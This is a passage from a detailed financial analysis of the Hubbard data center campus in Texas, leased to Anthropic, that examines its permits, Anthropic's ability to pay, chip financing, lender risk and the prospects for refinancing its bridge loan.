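Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected her victory to raise the cost of building data centers in Texas more than it limited their number. After the Democrats' gains in Congress, Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives predicted delays for the 800 to 1,000 data centers planned across the country and thought 10% of them would never go ahead. Hubbard should be safer than most because it is funded and already under construction.

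If Nexus already has a permit for about 600 megawatts, a pause until June 2027 might not delay the first building. By Cleanview's figures, 600 megawatts would be enough for the first building and half of the second, before counting spare generators. The rest of the plant, and the third and fourth buildings that depend on it, would have to wait, but Nexus would still have time to get a permit for a 2029 opening. If the permit for the entire plant is still pending, the same pause could leave Nexus with a finished building in October 2027 that it can't legally power from its own plant.

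## Can Anthropic pay for the campus?

Anthropic can easily afford the rent at Hubbard on its current revenue. A rough estimate puts rent and power at $1.9 billion a year, less than 3% of what the company was earning by the third quarter of 2026. The chips will probably cost more than five times as much. Hubbard is a small part of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, so the lenders' main worry is whether the company can keep paying for all of it for as long as the leases last.

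### Rent, power and gas

Anthropic won the site in a bidding process. It owes rent under its four leases and must pay for the plant's electricity. Neither Anthropic nor Nexus has announced the length or price of the leases, and coverage of Anthropic's securities filings doesn't link any figure in the filings to Hubbard.

Anthropic's other leases suggest how long this one may run. Its Nova Scotia lease lasts 20 years, as does its lease for about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data center company TeraWulf, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Global Data Center Hub reported that Anthropic's prospectus also mentions 20-year terms for certain power and data center deals, with payments that rise every year. Some of Anthropic's deals are "take-or-pay", meaning that it must pay for what it has reserved even if it doesn't use it.

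At some planned sites with their own gas plants, Anthropic will also pay for the fuel, whatever it costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). Hubbard is a planned site with its own gas plant, and the junior lenders would face less risk if Anthropic pays for the fuel there. If the campus uses 1,000 megawatts on average and gas costs $2.50 per million British thermal units, the fuel bill is about $190 million a year, or $16 million a month. If the price doubled and the project company had to pay the difference, it would lose as much income as if Anthropic's rent fell by 10%. In the hypothetical month above, a loss of that size was enough to stop all payments to the holding company.

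Leasing gave Anthropic a site where Nexus had already assembled the land, gas supply and engines. It also saved cash at a time when a $16 billion campus would have used most of what Anthropic had. At the end of 2025 the company held $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Six months later it held more than $130 billion and could have paid for the campus outright, though that would have left less for chips.

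In return, Anthropic gave up control over the construction and probably over the power plant. It also took on payments that it can't easily cut if it needs less computing than it expected.

### The chips cost more than the campus

Anthropic is to finance Hubbard's TPUs separately, with Broadcom's help. At least three of its Broadcom-backed chip financing deals are public, but the companies haven't said whether any covers Hubbard.

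A company with about $35 billion of debt bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to capefearadvisors. The TPUs are probably for the Fluidstack sites, because Epoch AI traced the same amount of chip debt to those sites.

In a separate $63 billion deal announced on October 26, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. Deliveries should begin in 2027, which would fit the timing of Hubbard's first building. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the amount outstanding, according to UA.News. For example, if the new company still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the equipment lenders would lose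 the other $11 billion.

A third deal, from March 2026, lets Anthropic pay some of its chip rent without cash. It can give Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debts that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). After five years, $10 billion of notes would grow to $15.4 billion. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the same notes would grow to $18.4 billion.

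These notes could help Hubbard's lenders in a bad year, because Anthropic could use them to pay for chips and keep its cash for rent. Anthropic would then owe more later.

### A year at Hubbard

The estimate below assumes that all four buildings are open and that 1.2 of the plant's 1.6 gigawatts reach the chips, with the rest going to cooling and spare capacity. The $35 billion of chip debt at the Fluidstack sites paid for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPUs, according to Epoch AI, so 1.2 gigawatts might cost $42 billion. Paying that off over five years, the length of Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, would take $10.5 billion a year at 8% interest. Rent and power cost $160 million a month, as in the earlier example.

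| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and power | 1.9 | 2.8% |
| Chips | 10.5 | 15.5% |
| Total | 12.4 | 18.3% |

The last column uses third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion multiplied by four, or about $68 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that quarterly rate, a year at Hubbard would have cost more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue.

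The rent figure is a guess, but even twice that amount would be less than 6% of Anthropic's revenue. The chip cost is also uncertain, and it matters more to Anthropic.

The high cost of the chips helps the landlord's lenders because, once the chips are installed, Anthropic has a strong reason to pay the rent for as long as it wants to run them. If it stopped paying for the campus, it would save $1.9 billion a year but lose the use of equipment that costs it $10.5 billion a year. That reason is much weaker before the chips arrive and again when their leases end. A 20-year campus lease would outlast four sets of chips, and Anthropic would have to decide each time whether to install new ones at Hubbard.

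### How Anthropic lost $104 billion and kept its cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become more valuable too, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. For example, a note that investors could exchange for 1% of Anthropic would rise in value from $5 billion to $10 billion if the company's value rose from $500 billion to $1 trillion. Anthropic would then report a $5 billion loss even though it had paid out no cash.

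The operating result is a better measure of whether the business can pay rent. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. That loss included a $2 billion charge for a donation program, which also used no cash. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity it reserves years ahead. That was about half of its computing bill for the quarter. Hubbard should eventually replace some of this short-term capacity, so a late opening would hurt Anthropic as well as the lenders.

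At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its only debt was $6.2 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon, not counting most of what it will owe under its leases. Its initial public offering in November brought in about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these come to about $211 billion, not counting what Anthropic has spent or earned since September. That would cover the estimated rent at Hubbard for more than a century, but Anthropic has promised far more than that to other suppliers.

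### Can revenue keep up with $895 billion of commitments?

Anthropic has to pay about $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The total reaches $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, so payments from October 2027 onward average about $116 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put the average cost of Anthropic's five largest computing deals at $103 billion a year.

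In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on computing. For its commitments of $116 billion a year to be the same share, revenue would have to average about $200 billion a year, nearly three times the current pace. The middle of that period is about 11 quarters away, so revenue would have to grow by about 10% a quarter. At 5% a quarter, revenue would reach only about $116 billion, all of which would go to the commitments, and Anthropic would have to pay its staff and other costs from savings or new capital.

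Anthropic's revenue has grown by far more than 10% a quarter, but growth is slowing. Revenue rose 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. If growth keeps falling steeply, Anthropic could find it hard to sustain 10% a quarter for almost three years.

Lenders can point to customers who keep spending more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950. Demand must also have exceeded what Anthropic could supply, because it bought $5 billion of expensive computing at short notice.

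From early 2027, Anthropic can also cancel its computing contract with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice. The contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so canceling would save about $37 billion a year, roughly 19 times the estimated rent at Hubbard. If Anthropic needed to save money, it would probably cancel that contract first.

Most of the other large deals are much harder to leave. Reuters found that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total of Anthropic's computing commitments was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Many of Anthropic's large customers, however, have no long-term contract, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned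 that this mismatch between Anthropic's commitments and its customers' would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

Beyond the $895.4 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power contract.

Some of Anthropic's funding depends on its growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its promised investment to revenue targets, as Rijo reported, and Broadcom's notes become more expensive if revenue falls short. Anthropic could also sell shares. At the offering price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so it could raise $15 billion by selling new shares worth 1% of the company. But a disappointing year would probably lower the share price just as Anthropic needed the money.

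The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade. It isn't clear which bonds he meant, because Anthropic's only reported debt is Amazon's notes. But the rating seems about right for a company with a lot of cash, little debt and huge commitments. It would explain why the banks wanted Google to back the leases.

Anthropic looks very likely to pay during the Hubbard campus's first years. Whether it can pay in the 2030s depends on how much AI companies can charge by then, and nobody can judge that well from two or three extraordinary years.

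### If Anthropic left

If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could abandon the leases, and American law generally limits a landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. Google would owe whatever it had guaranteed. Beyond that, the junior lenders would depend on what another tenant would pay.

The table shows how much that matters. It uses the same rent of $1.92 billion a year and running costs of $240 million, and assumes a buyer of the campus would want a 9% yearly return. As before, Nexus owes $15 billion of senior debt and $1.3 billion on the junior loan.

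| New tenant's rent | Income after running costs | Value of the campus | Junior lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Anthropic's | $1.68 billion | $18.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 10% lower | $1.49 billion | $16.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 15% lower | $1.39 billion | $15.5 billion | About $0.5 billion |
| 20% lower | $1.30 billion | $14.4 billion | Nothing |

The junior lenders start losing money if the new rent is about 11% below Anthropic's, and they lose everything if it is about 17% below. If the campus stood empty for a year and nobody paid the banks' interest, the senior debt would grow to nearly $16 billion, and the junior lenders would lose everything if the new rent were about 13% below Anthropic's.

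The result also depends heavily on the return the buyer requires. A buyer who accepted 8% would pay $16.2 billion even if rent were 20% lower, and the junior lenders would recover almost all their money.

Which row applies would probably depend on why Anthropic left. If it had lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more computing, and a site with its own power could be worth more to them than Anthropic had been paying. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits. The finished Hubbard campus would have power and permits, assuming Nexus gets the permits it needs.

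If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, Hubbard would compete for tenants with many other half-empty sites, including some of Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic formed a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC to develop more data centers for its use, according to Macquarie (2026). Hubbard is remote and has no grid connection, so it could be hard to fill, and Nexus couldn't sell the plant's electricity to anyone else.

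Few companies could use the whole campus, so a new tenant would have a lot of bargaining power. Nexus could instead rent each building to a different company, which would give it more potential tenants but probably take longer. A new tenant might also want changes to the cooling or wiring, and Nexus might have to pay for them.

The chips would complicate the search for a new tenant. They would belong to a leasing company with its own lenders, who could remove them and leave the buildings empty. A tenant that already used TPUs might prefer to rent the buildings with the chips in place and start work at once. Google is the obvious candidate. As guarantor and expected part owner, it would already be in the negotiations and would know how badly the other lenders needed a tenant.

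## Can the debt be refinanced, and who bears the risk if it cannot?

By early December 2026, Nexus had not announced a replacement for the banks' bridge loan. There was no public sign of a credit rating, a bond sale, a sale of the loan to a wider group of lenders or a change in the loan's terms. In November, Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, described the lenders as "stuck" with the Hubbard bridge loan. The remark is a passing one, but it fits the lack of news and suggests that the bank loan did close.

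### Why the banks want to leave early

Nexus has to replace the bridge loan because such loans usually come due within a few years, and rent would take decades to repay this one. If the project company paid the banks $110 million every month, as in the imaginary good month, it would need nearly 21 years to repay $15 billion at 6.5% interest.

Data center developers normally finish a project before they issue new debt to repay the construction loan, as 金融界 notes. The Hubbard banks planned to move the debt to the bond market earlier, as soon as Nexus had drawn the loans, according to an August 5 *Financial Times* report cited in 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋*. They expected to split it into several bonds and perhaps sell part of it as leveraged loans, which are loans to riskier companies that banks pass on to investors.

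Bloomberg's source described a similar plan two weeks later. Nexus might sell high-yield (junk) bonds later in 2026, and would need a credit rating to do so. The source called this one possibility among others.

The banks want to make room for more lending. A bank that has reached its limit on data centers can't make another loan, or earn the fee on it, until someone takes over an old one. Large banks had already spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on data centers leased to Oracle, according to 董.

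If no sale happens in the fall, that therefore doesn't mean Nexus has missed a payment. The bridge loan's due date isn't public. If it falls after the first buildings open, Nexus may have time to wait for a better market. Selling such debt or transferring its risk can take five months, a lending executive at a large European bank said, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. Five months from Eagle Point's announcement would be mid-January 2027. A sale before the end of 2026 now looks unlikely, but one in 2027 would not be unusually late.

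### What would a bond buyer check?

Buyers would probably start with the lease. Lenders like the kind of lease signed for a data center that Fleet Data Centers (2026) is building near Reno, Nevada. The only tenant has signed for 197 months, or more than 16 years. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The project's bonds come due in 2031, so the lease should outlast them by more than a decade.

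Hubbard's leases may be just as long, since Anthropic has signed for 20 years elsewhere. But investors have become more worried about terms that let a tenant end its lease early. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had rejected a deal because the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late, and lawyers described other contracts that allow this after a 180-day delay. If Anthropic had a 180-day right at Hubbard, it could end its lease on the first building in late April 2028 if the building still wasn't ready. Google's guarantee probably wouldn't cover the lost rent.

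The tenant's own credit is harder to judge. As of late October, none of the three main rating agencies had published a rating for Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The BB+ rating the blogger thezvi mentioned may come from another agency or be more recent. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told the newspaper that Anthropic's balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating, but that the agencies would also consider its spending commitments, short history and circular dealings with suppliers.

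An investment-grade rating for Anthropic would help Hubbard wherever Google's guarantee falls short. SpaceX got one from all three agencies soon after its own share offering. Anthropic also has a reason to seek one, because two such ratings would release the security it gave for a $15 billion credit line of its own. (Morgan Stanley leads that line too, but it is separate from the $15 billion for Hubbard.)

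Nexus might also fail to finish the data center. Google's support starts only at completion, which is why the *Financial Times* expected a junk rating. Fitch gave BB- and Moody's gave Ba3, both three steps below investment grade, to bonds that the developer Applied Digital sold to build a data center in North Dakota, according to Project Finance International's *DC deals go short*. Fitch had given the same BB- to Cipher's notes. Hubbard's first rating could easily be similar.

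Hubbard's power plant makes the debt harder to rate because lenders have to assess a data center and a power station in one deal. According to 董, Meta had to offer a higher yield on Project Walleye, which also has its own power, for this reason. In *Yes, but*, an analyst's note on data center finance, Nieboer estimates that sites with their own power start up in about 30 months, compared with 72 for sites on the grid. But they also carry permit and fuel risk. At a TeraWulf site where a power plant purchase and a gas pipeline were both pending, his team counted only half the capacity that management expected.

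Bond buyers could treat Hubbard the same way if part of its plant still lacks an air permit. They would at least expect the offering documents to list the permits, and that list would settle one of the main open questions about the campus.

The buildings' value without Anthropic also matters. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the investment firm KKR is avoiding data centers in remote places because they could be hard to reuse when their leases end. Hubbard is such a place. Because the bond lasts five years and the lease lasts 20, bond buyers would care less about what the buildings will be worth in the 2040s than about whether someone else would refinance the debt in 2031.

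### What similar bonds paid earlier in 2026

Fleet sold bonds for a second data center in May (Fleet Data Centers, 2026), and Cipher offered bonds in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). All three sales came before the market worsened.

| Borrower | 2026 | Amount | Rate | Tenant | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | February | $3.8 billion | 5.875% | Rated AA-, expected to be Nvidia | 197 months |
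| Fleet | May | $4.6 billion | 6.5% | Rated AA-, not named | 197 months |
| Cipher | June | $810 million | About 6.25%, as marketed | Amazon | 15 years |

The tenants are the biggest difference from Hubbard. Bloomberg's *Nvidia likely to lease data centre funded by $3.8 billion junk-bond sale* named Nvidia as the expected tenant in February, and in May Fleet described the tenant in the same words, as a company worth more than $3 trillion. Nvidia and Amazon have been profitable for years and would owe the rent themselves, whereas Anthropic had an operating loss in its latest quarter and depends on Google to reassure its landlord's lenders.

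Even with tenants like these, the bonds could be junk because the data centers had not been built yet. A strong tenant still kept the interest rate low. With a weaker tenant, Hubbard's bonds would have the same construction risk, but buyers would want a higher interest rate.

The two Fleet debt sales are nearly a controlled comparison, since each funds a data center with 200 megawatts of power for computers and the leases are equally long. The interest rate rose by 0.625 percentage points between February and May, but the debt also rose, from $19 million to $23 million per megawatt. Fleet also used some of the May money to repay its sponsor for earlier investments. The higher rate therefore partly reflects a riskier loan, and the rest may reflect a change in market conditions.

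Hubbard has $16.3 billion of debt. Assuming 1.2 gigawatts for computers, that is less than $14 million per megawatt, including the power plant. Nieboer's team puts the cost of a data center without chips at about $20 million per megawatt. At that rate, the campus would cost $24 billion, and either the owners have put in a lot of money or the project will need more. Nexus may also be building for less than the average cost. Nobody outside the deal can tell which of these explanations is right.

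Debt buyers have accepted a developer like Nexus before. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley offered $1.28 billion of five-year junk notes for another Texas data center, which has links to Google and is indirectly owned by TeraWulf and Fluidstack, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). Hubbard's bridge loan is 11 times that size, so the banks would need many more buyers or much larger purchases from the same ones.

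Two financings tied to Anthropic better show how lenders price the company itself. In the $35 billion deal for its TPUs, most of the Broadcom-backed senior debt pays 5.75%, and the junior debt, which Broadcom doesn't back, pays 8.5%, according to Epoch AI. The junior lenders get 2.75 percentage points more because they rank lower and have no guarantor. Their 8.5% is well below the 12% assumed for Eagle Point's loan, but they are lending against finished equipment, and the deal came before the worst of the market's troubles.

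Volta Infrastructure, which sells AI computing, got a much worse price on its debt in October. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) describes lenders as nervous about its Anthropic-backed project in Norway. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs eventually had to offer a yield above 11%, according to Bloomberg. Volta is probably a riskier borrower than Hubbard's project company because it has no reported guarantee from Google. Still, its loan shows that Anthropic's involvement is no longer enough by itself to get a developer a cheap loan.

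### What one percentage point costs

One extra percentage point of interest on $14 billion is $140 million a year. Assuming the leases fix the rent, Anthropic's rent wouldn't rise to cover it, so the extra interest would reduce the money left for the junior loan.

The table again uses the good month, with $160 million of rent. It assumes bonds replace the $14 billion bridge loan, the remaining $1 billion of senior debt still costs 6.5%, and scheduled principal stays at $29 million.

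| Rate on the bonds | Extra interest a year | Left over in the month | Debt service coverage ratio | Goes up to the holding company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | None | $25 million | 1.27 | $25 million |
| 7% | $70 million | $19 million | 1.21 | $19 million |
| 7.5% | $140 million | $13 million | 1.15 | Nothing |
| 8.5% | $280 million | $2 million | 1.05 | Nothing |

At 7.5%, the $13 million left over would just about pay the junior loan's interest. But the coverage ratio would be below the assumed minimum of 1.20, so the money would stay in the project company. A rate increase of just over half a point is enough to cause this, even with all four buildings open and Anthropic paying in full.

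Bond buyers wouldn't knowingly lend so much that the project would fail its own test, but they could lend less. With the same principal payments, the project could support about $13.2 billion of bonds at 7.5% and $11.6 billion at 8.5%. Someone would have to supply the missing $0.8 billion or $2.4 billion. The owners might pay it, or Nexus might look for more junior debt, whose lenders could demand to rank ahead of Eagle Point.

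They could also let Nexus postpone the principal. Octus reported in the summer that the data center company Yondr was preparing a high-yield bond with no scheduled repayments. On those terms Hubbard would pass its test even at 8.5%, and about $30 million a month could flow to the holding company. The junior lenders would be better off each month, but the $14 billion of debt ahead of theirs would not shrink.

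The campus would need to be refinanced again in any case. Fleet's February bonds repay 5% of the original amount each year, so more than three-quarters of the debt will still be outstanding when the bonds come due in 2031. If Nexus sold five-year bonds in 2027, it would have to borrow again in 2032. The buildings would be open by then, but Nexus would have to pay whatever interest rate lenders required.

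### The market since August

Lenders' mood changed in September, when Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. Force majeure clauses excuse a company from its obligations when events outside its control interfere. Oracle wanted the option to delay payments if the campus was late, and a person familiar with the project said it was a year behind because of trouble securing power, according to Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. The developer's parent, Blue Owl, said everyone remained committed.

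The case is uncomfortably similar to Hubbard. Jupiter is also a very large campus that will generate its own electricity from gas, and it has $18 billion in bank debt. According to Nieboer, it still lacked an air permit in November, and its gas pipeline had been delayed from August 2026 to February 2027. Hubbard seems further along, since Nexus says it has its permits and access to gas. But a buyer who has just seen Oracle do this will read Anthropic's leases very carefully.

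Borrowing costs were already rising before AI shares fell in November. The highest-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the beginning of the year and close to 7% by the fall, according to Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist cited by Bloomberg. She said that such bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%. At least 18 financings in the junk-bond and leveraged loan markets had double-digit yields.

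Fleet's junk bonds cost about one percentage point more than the best data center bonds in February. If that gap were the same today, a junk bond as good as Fleet's would cost about 8%, and Hubbard would have to pay more than that because of its weaker tenant and its power plant. By this rough estimate, the bottom row of the table is more realistic than the top one.

After the midterm elections, investors sold shares in companies that depend on new data centers. CoreWeave fell 9.9% in a day and the cooling-equipment makers Vertiv and Modine fell even more, while Alphabet gained 3.3%, according to The Daily Upside. Investors seemed to be separating companies that rely on the building boom from large technology companies with other income. On that view, Hubbard's guarantor is a safer company than its owner, which relies on the boom.

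A week and a half later, QTS, a better-known data center company owned by Blackstone, raised only about $300 million of the $800 million it had sought to refinance bank debt, Freedom Bunker reported, citing Bloomberg. Only $100 million of that came from notes sold to investors, at 2.45 percentage points over the benchmark, and the rest was another bank loan. QTS is investment grade and has many finished buildings, and its old bank loan stays in place.

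QTS also chose to borrow less. Blackstone didn't want to pay a rate that would make its other debt look cheap, and some investors already owned as much QTS debt as they were allowed to. Nexus has no other bonds to protect, and no investor has too much of its debt yet, but investors may well have too much debt that depends on Google or Anthropic.

Some banks have been selling data center loans at a loss. The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount* reported that HSBC sold about $300 million of the Jupiter loan for around 85 cents on the dollar, which implies a loss of about $45 million before fees. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) described an unnamed seller offering a dozen data center loans in early November, including part of a loan for a site where Oracle had sent its notice.

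Lending in Asia has also slowed, but mostly because new American limits on chip exports have led banks to pause loans to data centers with Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. A $3.1 billion loan that Nvidia had agreed to support has also stalled, and S&P has said it may cut Nvidia's rating over management and governance, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*. The export limits don't apply to a Texas campus. Nvidia's possible downgrade is more relevant because it shows that a guarantor's credit can weaken while the bonds that rely on it are still outstanding.

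The research firm BloombergNEF estimated in August that Texas's pause put 20% of planned American data center capacity at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Some bond buyers may now avoid the whole state. But delays elsewhere could make a finished campus with its own power more valuable, as Nexus's bankers would presumably argue.

### If nobody buys the bonds

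The banks would be affected first, because they would have $15 billion tied up for longer than they planned. They would probably extend the loan rather than seize an unfinished campus, in exchange for a fee, a higher rate or a claim on any spare cash. This would leave less money for the junior lenders. Bridge loans often contain automatic rate increases for this situation, but it isn't known whether Hubbard's does.

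A bank that sold its share at a discount would take the loss, and Nexus would still owe the full amount. But selling the debt could hurt the junior lenders later. Suppose a fund bought all $15 billion of the senior debt at 85 cents on the dollar, or $12.75 billion. If it then forced a sale of the campus for $14 billion, it would make $1.25 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing. The original banks would lose $1 billion if the campus sold at that price, so they have more reason to wait.

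The junior lenders would face the most risk if the bridge loan came due before the buildings opened, because Google's guarantee wouldn't yet apply and the campus would be hardest to sell. Extending the loan into 2028 would remove much of that risk, since by then Nexus should have finished two buildings and Anthropic may have a credit rating.

Google or Anthropic could also lend the money or buy out the banks. Both have far more than $15 billion in cash, and Anthropic needs the buildings. Neither has promised to do this, and a rescuer with that much bargaining power would have little reason to pay the junior lenders in full.

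### Is private credit the weak point?

The wider worry is that private loans to data centers are hard to track and depend on the same few companies. Reuters reported that Moody's expects the six biggest American technology companies to spend about $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2027, and much of the related construction relies on borrowed money. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg that it may soon be hard to find buyers for more risk from "the same handful of investment-grade backstop providers", though he wasn't predicting an imminent credit crunch.

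Hubbard's loan contracts, Google's guarantee and the names of most junior lenders are private, so outsiders can't work out how much each party would lose. The companies involved are also unusually closely linked. Morgan Stanley leads the banks financing Hubbard and those behind Anthropic's own credit line, is helping to finance Anthropic's chips, and helped underwrite its shares. If Anthropic got into trouble, Morgan Stanley could have problems with all of these loans at once.

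Others point to strong demand and strong guarantors. Energy Connects' *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* reports that the big technology companies' cash and low debt reassured investors in April. Farrell's *Wall Street skeptical of data centre boom amid AI investment concerns* reports that some bankers called the poor reception of AI-related share offerings in September a blip. Nieboer thinks there is enough capital overall, but too few investors willing to take particular risks at an acceptable price.

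Nieboer's version fits Hubbard best. Many investors would probably like to own a finished building with 15 years of rent from Anthropic and a guarantee from Google, but far fewer want to lend $14 billion while Nexus is still building a power plant. Long leases and strong guarantors help protect a working data center from losing its income, but they do little to reduce the risks before it opens.

Defenders of private credit also argue that its funds are safer lenders than banks because their investors can't all withdraw at once. Eagle Point Credit Company's shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't make the fund sell its Nexus loan to pay them back. However, the fund has borrowed heavily and may still have to sell assets to stay within its legal limits on borrowing.

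At Hubbard, though, private credit supplied only about 8% of the debt. If none of the junior loan were repaid, Eagle Point's clients and the other junior lenders would lose $1.3 billion, a painful amount for them but a small one for the financial system. The banks have more than ten times as much at stake. Even if they are eventually repaid in full, they have less room to lend to other developers while the Hubbard loan stays on their books.
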